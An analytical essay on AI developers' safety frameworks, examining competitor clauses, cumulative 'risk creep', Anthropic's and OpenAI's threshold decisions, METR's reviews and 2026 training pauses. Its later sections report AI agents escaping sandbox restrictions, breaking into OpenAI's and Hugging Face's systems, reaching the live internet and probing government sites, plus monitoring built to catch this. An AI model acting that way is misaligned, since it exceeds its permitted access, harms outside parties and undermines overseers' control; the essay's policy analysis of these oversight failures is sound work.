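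Under its May 2025 policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small" in that case. If it lowered its safeguards, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The 2023 version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe, and only after consulting the authorities.

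Both companies also used fixed baselines to determine when safeguards are due. Anthropic compared the danger a model posed before safeguards with the world of 2023, and OpenAI's biological threshold is set relative to the tools of 2021. The competitor clauses affect how strong the safeguards must be, so a developer can leave its threshold unchanged and still apply weaker safeguards on reaching it. OpenAI also lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors its safety advisers weigh when deciding whether safeguards are sufficient, without attaching any of the conditions in its competitor clause.

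By late 2026 the two companies' texts had diverged. In August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its 2025 framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI still cited the 2025 framework on 1 September, when it rated its model Astra in *Path to Astra*. On 28 September, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The 2025 clause therefore seems to have stayed in force until at least 28 September.

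Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical summary of the February version, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic commits itself to safety when it is in the lead and otherwise plans to match competitors' strong safety measures, unless it has made a considerable effort and failed. The 2025 policy treated rivals' conduct as grounds for an exception, and if he is right, that conduct is now part of the ordinary rule.

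### Five per cent at a time

Suppose three developers take turns releasing models, and each accepts a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, which starts at a 0.2% risk. The first developer releases a model with a 0.21% risk. The second compares its model with that one and releases at 0.2205%, and the third releases at about 0.23%. Then the first developer takes another turn. The cumulative risks below assume that the models' risks are independent.

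| Rounds | New models | Risk of the latest model | Cumulative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.23% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 15 | 0.42% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 0.86% | 13.1% |
| 20 | 60 | 3.7% | 52.8% |

After ten rounds, the latest model is more than four times as risky as the one that started the series. If a single developer followed the same rule with no others to compare itself with, its tenth model would carry a 0.33% risk, and the cumulative risk from all ten would be 2.6%. Three developers produce three times as many models, but their cumulative risk is five times as high because each treats the others' increases as its own starting point.

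If all three measured against the original 0.2%, no model could exceed 0.21%, and thirty models would carry a cumulative risk of 6.1%. A fixed baseline caps the risk of each model, but the cumulative risk still grows with every release.

The risk climbs this fast partly because the allowance is stated as a percentage of the existing risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends absolute terms instead, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. With a fixed allowance of 0.01 percentage points per model, the thirtieth model in the example would have a risk of 0.5% rather than 0.86%. The risk would still have no ceiling, but it would rise in a straight line. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in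 overall risk.

The rule also sets no limit on how often anyone may use it. *Marginal risk is BS*, a post in machine-learning researcher David Krueger's newsletter, points out that a developer can keep its marginal risk low just by taking smaller steps. In the example, a company that released three times as often would have the same effect as two extra competitors.

The example may exaggerate the total. As Krueger notes, developers use similar technology, so their models may be safe or dangerous together. In the extreme case, thirty models would carry no more risk than the riskiest one, 0.86%. He also notes that if two AIs go rogue and either alone would have killed everyone, the second adds no further harm.

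He added that last point after a reader of the post made it with a calculation. In the reader's example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 89.28%. With only two of the developers, it would be 86.4%, so each developer can correctly say that it adds less than three percentage points. But those three contributions add up to only 8.64 points, which leaves more than 80 points of risk that no developer counts as its own.

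### When does matching a rival add little risk?

The developers' justification is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model. Nobody can withdraw those weights, and Ostrey's safeguards won't stop a terrorist who knows about the rival's model. Strict safeguards would then burden Ostrey without making anyone much safer. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from an industry body to which all six companies belong, adds that a fixed baseline could put a careful developer at a disadvantage while others went ahead with weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI, and a baseline set in 2023 doesn't reflect those changes.

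Williams and colleagues accept that the argument is intuitive, and then list what has to be true for misuse to become no more likely:

- Bad actors must know that the rival's model can help them. They may know only the famous model, whose safeguards the developer is about to lower.
- They must be able to switch to the rival's model easily. A published model may demand more computing power and skill than a chatbot.
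- The two models must be no more useful together than apart. Williams and colleagues think this unlikely, since one model may be good at a stage where the other is weak.

The argument is weaker still for other dangers. Harms such as bad medical advice grow with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company harms more people. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping control, the second roughly doubles the risk of an escape, and several escaped models might make one another more dangerous.

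A developer must also find out whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are weaker, and whether lowering its own would leave total risk unchanged. In May 2025 Anthropic wasn't sure whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. Rivals may keep their safeguards secret for security reasons, and a company under commercial pressure will be inclined to think its own are better. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI said in December 2026 that it makes its safety choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. This lack of knowledge is hard to reconcile with a clause that depends on rigorous confirmation.

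Williams and colleagues see two ways that standards could erode even with perfect information. Standards could fall suddenly if one reckless company lowers its safeguards and the others follow to avoid falling behind. They could also erode gradually, as in the "boiling frog" scenario, where many companies each make a decision that adds a little risk and nobody notices the total. The Frontier Model Forum calls this gradual version "risk creep": many models may together raise the risk a great deal, even if none of them alone crosses a threshold for new risk. The industry deserves credit for the fact that its own association named the problem, though the association left open which baseline to use.

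OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay more protective than the rival's offers some protection. If every developer kept to such a rule, no one could use a competitor as an excuse for having the weakest safeguards. European transport regulators similarly require new systems to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. The condition limits how far safeguards can fall, but total risk can still rise, because a more capable model can be more dangerous even with slightly better safeguards. The word "meaningfully" also leaves room for small increases, and OpenAI doesn't say whether it would add them up.

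All this describes what the clauses permit. Williams and colleagues report no case of a developer invoking one, so in 2025 the boiling frog scenario was a prediction about how developers would use them.

They also suggest that a court might reject a developer's reasoning. They imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill even if he had never worked there, but some courts would hold all five liable.

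### Slicing on purpose

The three developers in the example never planned the total. Salami tactics are the deliberate version, in which someone takes what they want in slices too small to provoke the response that taking it all at once would. The phrase is usually credited to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who boasted of having disposed of his opponents this way in the 1940s.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the tactic in *Arms and Influence* (1966) with the example of a child whose parents forbid him to go into the water. The child sits on the bank and puts his feet in, which hardly counts as going in. He stands up, and is no wetter than before. Then he starts to wade, and goes a little deeper while his parents are still deciding whether this is different. Soon they are pleading with him to stay in sight.

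A threat to punish a large breach doesn't deter a small one, because the defender would lose more by carrying out the threat than by allowing the small breach. Suppose the defender loses 10 points by responding and 1 point for each small breach it allows, and the challenger wants to make 30 of them. The defender would resist all 30 at once, and the challenger knows it. If the challenger makes only one, the defender can allow it and plan to respond to the next, losing 1 point now to put off losing 10. The same is true at the next breach, and a defender who reasons this way every time will lose all 30 points.

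Like Ostrey's head of product, the defender makes the mistake of comparing each slice only with the one before. If it knew that 29 more were coming, it would respond to the first. The challenger therefore needs an innocent explanation for each slice, so that each could seem to be the last.

In 1995 the Philippines found that China had built structures on stilts at Mischief Reef in the South China Sea. China described them as shelters for fishermen, and a few years later replaced them with larger concrete buildings. In 2015 it dredged up more than five square kilometres of new land, and then built a runway. An international tribunal ruled in 2016 that the reef lay within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone and that the construction had violated Philippine rights. In 2022 the commander of US forces in the region said that China had fully militarised the island. The United States had promised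 in a 1951 treaty to help the Philippines against an armed attack, but building shelters and dredging land did not count as one.

We can't infer from this sequence that China planned a runway in 1995. It may have intended every step from the start or taken each opportunity as it came. China claims the reef as its own territory and rejected the ruling.

### Do developers slice?

Salami tactics require a defender who makes a threat and a challenger who keeps each move too small to trigger it. Most AI developers have set and enforced their own thresholds, so for much of the time since 2023 they have had no outside defender to outmanoeuvre. That has begun to change. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices fit California's law on frontier AI and the EU's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). A regulator whose only serious sanction was to ban a model would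 be in the same position as Schelling's parents, because it would be unlikely to ban a popular product over one minor update.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, but its examples include incremental updates only when they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A long run of ordinary updates might therefore add up to a large change without triggering new tests. The framework also covers any update with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, which should catch such a run eventually if someone is tracking the cumulative change. The existence of this gap doesn't show that anyone has used it.

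Some of the developers' behavior fits poorly with a plan to evade regulators. In its 2025 clause, Anthropic committed to lobbying for regulation if it ever lowered its safeguards. In December 2026, OpenAI proposed that all companies prove their safeguards adequate whenever a model is about to pass a shared capability limit. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a company can ask for rules it doesn't expect to be adopted.

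The size of the steps would be more informative. Suppose a regulator required a full review of any update that raised a model's score on some test by at least 10%. A company that was deliberately slicing its updates to avoid review would release a suspicious number at 8% or 9%, and if the regulator lowered the trigger to 5%, the company's updates would shrink to 4%. If a company was only drifting, the size of its updates would depend on engineering and sales, and moving the trigger would change little.

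The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A regulator can deter a slicer by keeping the exact trigger secret, or by punishing small breaches with small penalties that it would really impose. Schelling recommended dividing up a threat in this way in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Neither measure would do much about the three developers in the example, who would each pass an honest audit of their 5% rule, so somebody has to add their risks together. Caputo, Campos and colleagues observe in *Risk Tiers* (2025) that discussions of risk management often focus on one company at a time, although society accepts the risk from all of them at once. They want companies to report risk in a standard form so that governments can see the total.

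## What have AI developers done as models neared their thresholds?

Until someone collects those figures, a developer's own safety framework is the main limit on its next step. Since 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have both had models close enough to their thresholds that they had to decide how to respond. The table shows whether, in each episode, the developer honoured the threshold, judged that it had not been reached, or rewrote it. There is no clear case of a developer agreeing that it had crossed a threshold and then ignoring what its framework required.

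| Date | What the developer did | Class |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, unsure whether the model needed them | Honoured, under a security standard loosened eight days earlier |
| February 2026 | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 after the model had outgrown most tests for automated research | Judged not reached |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity | Honoured as a precaution |
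| February 2026 | Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause alone | Rewritten |
| August 2026 | Anthropic put the speed-up of its research by AI at less than a factor of two | Judged not reached |
| September 2026 | OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and released it with restrictions | Honoured, by a standard OpenAI set itself |
| November 2026 | Anthropic declared its research threshold met and continued | Too early to class, since the policy no longer required a stop |

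### Anthropic's first thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the higher the level it needed. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the safeguards at each level were supposed to keep risk acceptable, and that Anthropic had committed to pausing development if it could not meet them.

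Before February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if they had passed one and the ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, did not clearly meet either condition. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. It had not shown that the model would, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. These included classifiers, which are separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and tighter security for the model's weights.

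This is the best example so far of a threshold working as intended. Anthropic applied the safeguards even though it wasn't sure they were needed, and its engineers had built them in time because, under the policy, a model would one day need them. Anthropic calls this effect a "forcing function" and counts it among the policy's successes.

It was also a fairly easy test. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to withhold the model. And a policy revision that took effect eight days earlier had dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security withstand sophisticated insiders. This change led to Greenblatt's suspicion about the company's security.

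### The opinion of sixteen employees

Anthropic also had a threshold for AI research, because a model that helps build its successors could bring every other danger sooner. In March 2025, it promised new protections for any model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or speed up scaling too much, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*.

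By February 2026, most of the automated tests for this threshold could no longer show that Claude Opus 4.6 was below it, because the model scored too high on them. This is according to its system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's abilities and safety. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. None of them thought the model could be made into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and Anthropic judged that the model had not reached the threshold.

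Even if the 16 had been a random sample, their unanimous answer would be compatible with up to 17% of their colleagues disagreeing, by the calculation used earlier for a run of clean steps. People who use a model every day know a lot about it, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

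Anthropic set out its case in a risk report in February. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the report's section on automated research and found the case inadequately supported and the survey weak. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that Anthropic had overlooked a middle possibility, in which AI greatly speeds up research before it can replace the researchers. Anthropic would face this situation in the autumn. The review also came too late to inform the next step, because Anthropic already had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

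Anthropic could not rule out the danger with Opus 4 and assumed that it was real. Its tests of Opus 4.6 again could not rule out the ability in question, but this time Anthropic used its employees' opinions to conclude that the model lacked it. The consequences were milder than they sound, since the ASL-3 safeguards stayed on and Anthropic published a separate report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work.

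### A policy without a promised pause

Less than three weeks after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced the policy with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version took effect on 24 February and dropped the commitment that Anthropic would pause regardless of what other companies did.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If a careful company paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky, who had argued for the change, adds that the company had always been able to revise the policy, although readers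 could easily have thought it had given up that option.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which Anthropic calls "not hard commitments". Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, must approve the risk report if the company justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk that other developers already impose.

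By July 2026, the threshold for research had also changed and no longer referred to an entry-level researcher. A model would now have to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress would have to double. Anthropic notes that it might be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure. The old policy had one, and Opus 4.6 came close enough to it that tests could not show whether the model had crossed it. A separate threshold for AI systems that could sabotage important work partly fills the gap, since it applies to models that are far from able to replace every researcher.

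Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another. He gives the company credit for announcing the change openly. After analyzing the details, he concludes that the new document is a plan of action and that nothing in it is likely to bind the company. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the change in a list of Anthropic's retreats from caution. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded with a list of costly decisions in favor of caution, such as delaying the release of a Mythos model and supporting California's AI safety law.

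Under Quinn's rule, a plan binds unless its maker learns something the plan did not anticipate. Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors and that they might be less careful, so their existence was no reason to revise its plan. But it had presumably hoped that governments would act and that experts would agree on how dangerous each model was, and neither had happened by 2026. This could justify a different promise. It is less clear that it justifies dropping the promise to pause when no competitor had yet forced Anthropic to decide whether to keep it.

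### Is 1.97 less than two?

The relevant threshold in November 2026 was the doubling of progress, which occurs when one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. In Anthropic's example, effective computing power, which combines more hardware with better algorithms, normally grows ninefold in a year. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year.

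The policy also requires the new rate to be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress. Earlier versions used a fixed baseline, the average pace from 2018 to 2024. The newer baseline depends partly on what Anthropic would have expected, which outsiders cannot look up.

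Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it was less sure in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

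So the public statement was accurate, but only just. In Anthropic's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean 76-fold growth in a year instead of 81-fold, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell these apart. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2 and was as likely to be too high as too low, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor was at least two. Anthropic's belief that it had probably overestimated would lower that figure, but readers of "less than a factor of two" could not have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

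In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 5 November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

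Anthropic designed the threshold as an early warning, so it could be crossed while risk was still low. Crossing it in July would have meant that Anthropic's planned precautions were due almost four months before the company said so, but not that the company should have stopped in July. This suggests that a developer can also cross a threshold without noticing. From outside, that may be hard to distinguish from a developer noticing and keeping quiet.

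### Eleven weeks inside the company

On the same day, METR published a much larger study, the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers had spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

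One piece of evidence came from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the estimate as 1.9 times the rate before October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors that do the same in turn.)

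Staff using the most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure comes from interviews and informal polls, so it has the same weakness as the survey of 16. Even if it is accurate, progress could have only doubled, because research also depends on experiments and computing power.

Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the trend had not changed, apart from one jump, so the public could not have reached METR's conclusion from those models. The estimate of 1.9 depended on three models that Anthropic had kept for internal use. Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August and September, and the third in September and October. It had therefore completed two more by the time METR published its view on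 whether the July models had crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy and thought the threshold "has already been crossed".

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the redactions. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued that publishing the details would show competitors how to go faster, which would make the danger worse. That concern is reasonable, but it also gives a company a stronger case for hiding its methods as its research accelerates.

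METR's position had at least improved since October, when Anthropic could have vetoed all of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which examined another part of the August report. Anthropic removed nothing from that review. By November, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them.

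### A threshold met by no particular model

The clearest account of Anthropic's threshold came in the prospectus it was preparing that autumn to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions. In the first, dated 26 October, the company warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress".

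Anthropic released two variants of a new model, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before that last filing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Anthropic wrote in the Mythos system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

The two statements do not contradict each other. The policy allows Anthropic to count progress that it either observes or expects, and the pace of progress is a property of a series of models, not of any one model. This is a strength of the threshold, because the company has to look at the whole series instead of comparing each model only with the last. Counting expected progress also addresses the problem that benchmark scores reveal an acceleration only after the research that caused it is over.

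But a forecast is harder to check than a test result. The filing does not identify the future models or give the acceleration that Anthropic expects from them, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The statement may have appeared first in the prospectus because investors can sue over a misleading one, in which case the public learned about a safety threshold more because of securities law than because of the safety policy.

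### What Anthropic then had to do

Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic's plan at this threshold is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by employees or models;
- assess systematically how Claude tends to behave, partly by studying its internal workings;
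- make its own testers better at finding ways round the safeguards than all the participants in its public bounty programme combined;
- publish risk reports on this work, reviewed by at least one outside expert.

None of this requires Anthropic to stop if a measure is late. The company would "strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, which leaves the decision to its executives. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry. Under that standard, a developer at this threshold should make a strong case that even a leading state could not steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe, that no employee, including the chief executive, could do so, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic will not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. The threshold was met about eight and a half months after Anthropic removed the rule that would have made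 missing safeguards a reason to pause.

The duty to seek outside review also has a gap. The policy requires a full review when a risk report is significantly redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, defined as one that crosses the research threshold. If the series has met the threshold but Anthropic says its newest model has not crossed it, the company could argue that this duty does not yet apply. The separate plan for outsiders to review the risk reports may make the argument pointless, but Anthropic wrote on 10 November that it was still "evaluating the implications". The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, it had not done so for the August report.

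### The critics before the share sale

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* lists the economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl among the signatories. They included both supporters of faster AI development and people who want to slow it down. One complaint was that Anthropic had used its reputation for safety to win trust while retreating from its commitments. Mint connects this complaint to Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment in February.

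Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, was another signatory. UA.News' *More than 80 experts warn investors ahead of Anthropic’s IPO* reports his criticism that Anthropic's executives warn uncontrolled AI could lead to human extinction within a decade, yet the company is speeding up development of such systems and presenting this to investors as a competitive advantage.

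The prospectus supports part of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as making the use of AI to build better AI the core of the business plan, and as warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. In his reading, the company is willing to slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Anthropic is therefore promoting to investors the same acceleration that its safety policy treats as a sign of danger, and the people who decide whether it has gone too far are also responsible for achieving it.

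Tegmark's criticism doesn't show that Anthropic misjudged the threshold, and METR's finding of low risk in July counts against the idea that the company was already reckless then. Anthropic could reply that it invited the investigation, and that it acted earlier than it had to by declaring the threshold met based on a forecast. It also did more than its policy required. On 30 November, Amodei said that the company had delayed a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, according to Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој*. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, unlike one it has promised.

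### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's framework contained an explicit requirement to stop for longer than Anthropic's. The first version, from December 2023, barred OpenAI from releasing a model that still rated "High" after safeguards, and from continuing to develop one that still rated "Critical". Version 2 rates a model's abilities alone and considers the safeguards separately.

In cybersecurity, a High model removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a Critical model would need, so the framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified them.

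In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. OpenAI did so as a precaution, much as Anthropic had with Opus 4. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had. Two days later, it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and OpenAI reserved the model's full abilities for a small group of testers.

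In its framework, OpenAI promised to halt only until it had specified adequate safeguards, though many people would expect a model rated Critical to stay in the laboratory. The company held back some of its training in August before going ahead, so on that narrower reading it honoured the threshold. It also announced the rating itself, when it could have looked for reasons to rate the model High.

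But OpenAI chose the safeguards, decided that they were sufficient and set the release date. Its rewritten framework was still unfinished, so outsiders had no complete standard to check Astra against before its release. OpenAI's first Critical model in cybersecurity came seven months after its first High one. A developer that hasn't written the requirements for its highest level in advance may have to write them when the model is ready for release and customers want it.

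The restrictions on release also address only part of the danger. A classifier that refuses customers' requests doesn't stop an agent from attacking another company's systems during testing, as OpenAI's agents had done in July. Safeguards during development are meant to prevent such attacks, but they are the hardest for outsiders to see.

OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself is much higher than Anthropic's threshold. One way for a model to reach it is to make a generation's worth of progress possible in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028. If OpenAI's research sped up by a factor of 1.9, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, it would be less than halfway to Critical. Anthropic has declared its own threshold met at about that pace.

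## When have AI developers stopped, and why did they start again?

OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work in 2026. These halts are the main evidence against the claim that a developer will always take one more step. In each case, the developer decided for itself when it could resume. However, neither company stopped training when AI began to speed up its research.

| When | What stopped | Main reason given | How long |
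|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic's release of a Mythos model | Too dangerous for the public | About four months |
| August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | An incident in July, and signs that Astra might be "Critical" | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI's largest planned training run of this kind | The same | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic's outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Break-ins during testing | Several weeks for the training environments |
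| September | OpenAI's training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent reached the internet | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI's public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour | Open-ended |
| November to January | Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | A higher safety standard | At least six weeks |

### Two weeks in August

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could carry out cyberattacks when run with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

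OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed each kind of work separately. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, on its latest models intended for release.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the July incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required a halt at that level, so a preset threshold probably had some effect. But the first restrictions came immediately after the incident, and we can't tell whether the threshold alone would have stopped anything.

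Much of the paused work could resume once OpenAI had moved it to an environment that met new security standards. For the largest run, OpenAI wanted to train on a smaller scale first, check its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" (evidence that the AI system behaves as intended). It didn't say how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August, ten days after the announcement.

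OpenAI had faced a similar decision earlier in 2026, after it stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks. Before bringing the model back, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged that everything it missed was of low severity. The test was sensible, but it could only measure how well the monitoring handled failures that OpenAI already knew about.

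OpenAI says the August measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no total. It estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Experts told Fortune (2026) that investigating the July incident probably cost $4 million to $15 million in computing power, though OpenAI would have had to pay for that whether or not it paused training.

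One of the new rules may matter more than the two weeks. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof from the night before the Challenger launch, when engineers had to prove that the shuttle was not ready. However, the rule applies to one activity at a time, not to the decision to train a more capable model.

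### Eleven days in September

On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another agent reached the internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the agent was doing a search task during training and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, and announced this on 25 September. The Chinese news site Qianlong reported in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other companies kept running.

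Reports differ on the date of the incident and the reason for the pause. OpenAI's own report attributes the pause to the incident of 20 September, and OpenAI counts 11 days from the start of the pause to 1 October, when it resumed. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September, which doesn't fit that count. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* links the pause to a different set of incidents, in which agents had probed government websites.

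OpenAI had judged the run safe because it assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but monitoring did work. Qianlong reports that the system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it within another three. OpenAI still stopped far more than the affected run. NASA had kept flying after hot gas got past a main O-ring and the backup held, so on this occasion OpenAI treated a partial failure more seriously than NASA did.

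The company also set fairly specific conditions for resuming. It would confirm that it had closed the gap and do further red-teaming, which means attacking its own systems to find weaknesses. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI's testing agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape isolated environments, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. It abandoned the run in which the incident had happened, even though that run's reward system had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour.

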